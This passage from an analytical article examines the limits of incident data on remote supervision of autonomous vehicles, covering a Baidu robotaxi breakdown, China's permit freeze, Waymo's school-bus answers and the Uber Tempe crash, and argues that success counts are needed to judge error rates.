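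That describes the event more than it explains it. The fault could have been in the cars' software, in Baidu's data centres or in the network between them, and each would require a different remedy. If the cars had lost contact with the company, more remote supervisors could not have helped, because they would have received no requests. If the connection was working but the driving software had stopped, supervisors might have faced more than 100 requests within a few minutes, and a larger staff could have shortened the wait.

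Gioino reports that the breakdown trapped passengers for up to two hours, some of them on overpasses and elevated roads. That figure doesn't measure how long passengers took to reach a supervisor. A passenger might have spoken to one within a minute and then waited two hours for someone to arrive, or might have spent most of that time trying to get an answer. Struggling to get an answer would be much more frightening for a passenger who couldn't safely get out, and it would point to a failure of remote support as well as of the cars.

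A company could reduce the chance of stranding passengers on an elevated road by giving each car a simple backup system that can drive to the next exit without contact with the data centre. This would help only if the backup did not depend on whatever had failed.

China's response was much broader than any in the United States. A few weeks after the breakdown, the government suspended new permits for autonomous driving nationwide, Gioino writes, citing Bloomberg. Companies could not add cars to their fleets, start new tests or expand to more cities. A freeze limits how many cars the next shared failure can stop, but it doesn't fix the cars already on the road. It also affects companies whose systems may not have the same weakness.

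### The missing successes

People noticed all of these failures because they happened in public and caused harm, disruption or an obvious violation. School buses in Austin, for example, have cameras that photograph vehicles passing them illegally. If an agent correctly answers "Yes" and the car stays where it is, those cameras have no violation to record.

Incident reports can't show how often supervisors succeed. Suppose investigators find that agents gave ten wrong answers to questions about school buses. The error rate would be 1 per cent if agents had answered 1,000 such questions, but 0.01 per cent if they had answered 100,000. The first rate would be alarming and the second might be lower than most human drivers', but the ten incidents would look the same in both cases.

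The blackout figures also lack the total number of requests. Assuming each stop of two minutes or more came from a different request, 80 per cent of requests led to one if the cars sent 2,000, but only 8 per cent did if they sent 20,000. Waymo's remote assistance would have broken down almost completely in the first case, but coped with most of the demand in the second.

The NTSB found that the operator in the Tempe crash was looking at her phone and that an attentive person would have had time to act. It could not determine how much her habit had increased the risk without comparing her with operators who did not crash. Uber's cameras had recorded the trips needed for this comparison. If the other operators also looked down for a third of the time, as she did, then that level of distraction had been common over thousands of laps without a death. If they looked down for only 5 per cent of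 the time, she was an exception, and supervising her better might have been enough.

The Austin incident shows that a Waymo car can act on a wrong answer from one of the company's agents, but nobody can calculate from this one case how often that happens. The NTSB could fill part of this gap by publishing in its final report how many questions about school buses the agents have answered, and how many they got right.
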